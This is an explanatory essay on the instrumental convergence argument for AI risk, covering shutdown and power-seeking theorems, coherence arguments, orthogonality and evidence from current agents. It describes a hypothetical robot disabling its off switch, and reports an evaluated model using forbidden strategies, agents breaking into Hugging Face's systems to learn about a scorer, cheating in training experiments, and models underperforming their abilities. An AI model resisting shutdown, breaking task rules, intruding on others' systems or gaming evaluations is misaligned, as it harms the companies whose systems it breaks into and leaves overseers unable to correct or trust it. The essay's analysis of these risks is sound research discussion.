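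A defender of the theorem can reply that goals about the outside world treat all dreams alike but distinguish among the many things an agent could do outside. This is plausible for an agent that wants paperclips or cures. But the reply assumes that agents' goals are about the outside world, and that assumption needs evidence from training.

Thorstad also points out that a result about shutdown supports a later step of the argument. The result suggests why people might be unable to stop an agent that was trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try to do so.

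### Agents with random utility functions

Tarsney avoids some of the theorem's assumptions by giving agents a utility function over final outcomes instead of rewards at each step. He considers an agent whose utility function is random in a weak sense. No outcome is more likely than another to have a given utility, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent is almost certain to care about something.

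Under Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, plus at least one more. He proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Staying on usually gives an agent more power than being off, since an agent that is on could do nothing and get roughly the same result. Free information also never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can ignore it.

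Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, objects that a similar definition of power makes the claim true but uninteresting, because if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that his results also show that agents may give things up and take risks to gain power, and that they support more specific claims about survival and information. He concedes that real choices nearly always open some options and close others, so his simplest definition rarely ranks one choice above another.

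He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents tend to choose. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between a veto and a boost. The veto lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, expects 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, expects 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. Without knowing which sort of agent is more common, we can't predict whether a random agent will prefer the veto or the boost.

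Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent of this kind. Whether an agent would try to get it depends on the risk. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to the agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. If its present prospects are worth 0.2, it should try when its chance of success is above 20%, but if they are worth 0.9, it should try only when the chance is above 90%. Tarsney concludes that the argument is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than of agents in a world like the present one, where nobody can get close to it.

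Other philosophers are more sceptical. Tarsney names Nate Sharadin as a critic of instrumental convergence arguments in general. According to Thorstad, Gallow accepts that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering people could close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow's argument seems right for an agent that wants trade or conversation, but less so for one that wants only paperclips.

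### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, though he doubts a common argument that advanced agents will have to. As Levine describes it, the argument is that an agent with circular preferences will pay for trades that bring it back to where it started, so competition may favour agents without such preferences. For example, suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a plum and a plum to an apple, and pays a penny for each swap. After three swaps, it has the fruit it started with and three pence less. An agent whose preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms avoids this and acts as if it were maximising a utility function.

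Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that having a utility function in this sense does not make an agent goal-directed, because every behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* constructs such a function by rating whatever the agent did above everything else it could have done.

A robot that moves left or right three times has eight possible histories. If it goes left, right, left, it has maximised a utility function that assigns 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven. If it had gone right three times, it would have maximised a different function, which assigns 1 to that history instead. An observer who knows only that the robot has some utility function therefore cannot rule out any of the eight histories in advance or predict the robot's next move. The fruit trader can also have a utility function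 that ranks the history of trading in circles highest.

Not every utility function of this kind makes power useful, either. A robot that assigns utility 1 to standing still until someone switches it off, and 0 to everything else, has no reason to resist being switched off. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains that since not all behaviour endangers humanity, a notion of goal-directedness that fits every behaviour cannot imply that AI is dangerous. Grace herself argues against Shah's conclusion. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound, but argues that it misses a connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour.

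One reply is to let utility depend only on outcomes. Suppose the robot cares only about where it is after three moves. It can end up one step to the left of where it started by moving left twice and right once, in any of three orders. If someone blocks one of these routes, an observer who knows the robot wants to be there can predict that it will take another. Similarly, if the trader cares only about the fruit and money it ends up with, its behavior can no longer be justified. A utility that depends only on outcomes is close to what classical planners call a "goal", which is a condition on states. It also makes resources useful, because they help an agent reach many outcomes.

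But agents can also care about how they reach an outcome. Tarsney considers an agent that is averse to seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, this aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power, so power-seeking could still be the more common tendency. However, developers know more than this about the agents they train, and they can try to train them to have the aversion.

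Another reply is that if developers give agents long tasks and reward them for results, training should favour agents that find ways to get results. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* treats one common argument for AI risk as a concern specifically about long-term goals, and tasks are getting longer. Levine reports that the 50% time horizon of AI systems on software tasks rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026.

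Training on results makes behaviour directed at outcomes more likely, but it doesn't determine which outcomes an agent pursues or whether the agent cares about anything else. Levine notes that a trained agent often does not adopt its reward as its utility function, as happened in CoinRun. That limits what Turner and colleagues' theorem implies about trained agents, because the theorem covers policies that are optimal for their rewards.

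### Intelligence that can question its goals

"Intelligence" may also change its meaning during the argument. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that the first premise needs general intelligence, while the second needs instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to given ends. The conclusion does not follow if the premises use different notions of intelligence, and Müller and Cannon argue that at least one premise is false if both use the same notion.

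If the paperclip system can outwit everyone who tries to stop it, it can presumably think about almost any subject, including whether paperclips are worth making. A system that couldn't consider that question would lack an ability that people have, so it is less clear that it could outwit them.

One can reply that understanding a question does not mean being moved by the answer. A con man may understand his victims' moral views very well and use that understanding to deceive them. The paperclip system might consider giving up its goal of making paperclips and decide against it because it predicts that this would lead to fewer paperclips. But this reply assumes the system judges every proposal by a fixed utility function. People sometimes give up a final goal after thinking about it, and a system whose goals worked more like theirs might do the same.

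People could also lose control of a system with only instrumental intelligence. A program that was very good at breaking into computers and copying itself might be hard to stop even if it couldn't reflect on its purpose. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, but they deny that superintelligence would be the cause. The remaining disagreement is about how much damage such a system could do.

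*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a different complaint, that people defend orthogonality as a claim about what is possible and then use it as though it showed that hostile AI is likely. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, but this is extremely unlikely. Similarly, the possibility of a superintelligent paperclip maximiser doesn't show how often developers would produce one. Tarsney needs only the modest premise that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. If that is true, developers have to find some other reason to be confident about an agent's goals before they release it.

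### A maximiser, a planner and a creature of habit

A robot that delivers parcels in an office maximises its return. It receives a reward of 1 for each day of work, with a discount factor of 0.99 per day, so working for ever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while being switched off for good has a value of 0. If someone is about to switch it off, and disabling the switch would take two days without reward, doing so has a value of 0.99² × 100 ≈ 98. The robot should therefore disable the switch unless its designers impose a penalty of more than about 98 for doing so. If it were rewarded only for delivering one parcel, it would lose nothing by being switched off afterwards. Until then, it would have a reason to take any free resource that raised its chance of success, even from 99% to 99.1%.

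The second robot makes plans of the kind Bratman describes. It intends to deliver a parcel by noon, so it needs to stay switched on until then and be able to use the lift. Once it has settled on a good enough route, it stops looking for a better one. Its other intentions, such as staying out of locked offices, rule out some ways of arriving sooner. When it has delivered the parcel, that intention no longer gives it a reason to stay on. But a planner can also adopt an end that it never finishes achieving, such as keeping a firm's sales growing, and it might then plan to stop people from interfering.

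The third robot follows habits that training strengthened. Staying on would help it deliver parcels, but that fact doesn't affect what it does, so it won't protect its switch unless its training rewarded something similar. Its habits could still include gathering resources. The game agent that collected more keys than it could use had such a habit, and an agent like that may keep gathering when it has no reason to.

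| Step of the argument | Return maximiser | Planner | Agent with habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ability can go with almost any final goal | Yes, if its rewards can be anything | Yes, unless it revises its ends when it reflects | Unclear, since its habits may not serve any final goal |
| Resources and staying on are useful | For most rewards, under Turner and colleagues' assumptions | Usually, until it completes its plans | Often, by the standard of its training |
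| The agent therefore pursues them | Yes, if the gain exceeds the cost | Only if they fit its other intentions | No, though training may have rewarded similar behaviour |
| It pursues enough to disempower people | If it could succeed and its rewards don't count heavily against it | If its plans require it and no other intention forbids it | Only if its habits happen to add up to this |

### What current systems resemble

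Many AI agents are built to work like the planner. Tarsney describes "language agents", which use a language model to plan how to achieve a user's objective, as Plan-and-Act does. But a written plan is weak evidence of an intention in Bratman's sense, because a model could reconsider the plan at every step.

Other evidence suggests that models have habits and do not fully maximise. Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested did worse than their abilities allowed, and the model in Arghal and colleagues' grids was drawn to useless keys. Both studies used models weaker than the best current ones, and short tasks, in which an agent has little to gain from extra resources.

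Thorstad tested an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI system, told to cure cancer quickly, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it refused, giving moral reasons. He argues that language models understand instructions too well to pursue them at all costs. This is a fair reply to people who imagine a system that takes every instruction literally, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it will do in a long task. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol used strategies that its tasks forbade, so a model may break a rule even when its instructions include that rule.

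The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a month after the date of Thorstad's paper, is better evidence that at least some agents pursue the instrumental goals that would be useful to them. If METR is right that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, they broke into another company's systems to get information, which instrumental convergence predicts agents will seek. The attack is weaker evidence for the argument's last step, because the agents seem to have wanted to pass an evaluation, and METR's conclusion does not suggest that they wanted lasting control over anyone.

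In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments with cheating, a change in the training instructions had a large effect on what the models learned to do. This is a reason not to treat the goals of trained agents as if they were drawn at random.
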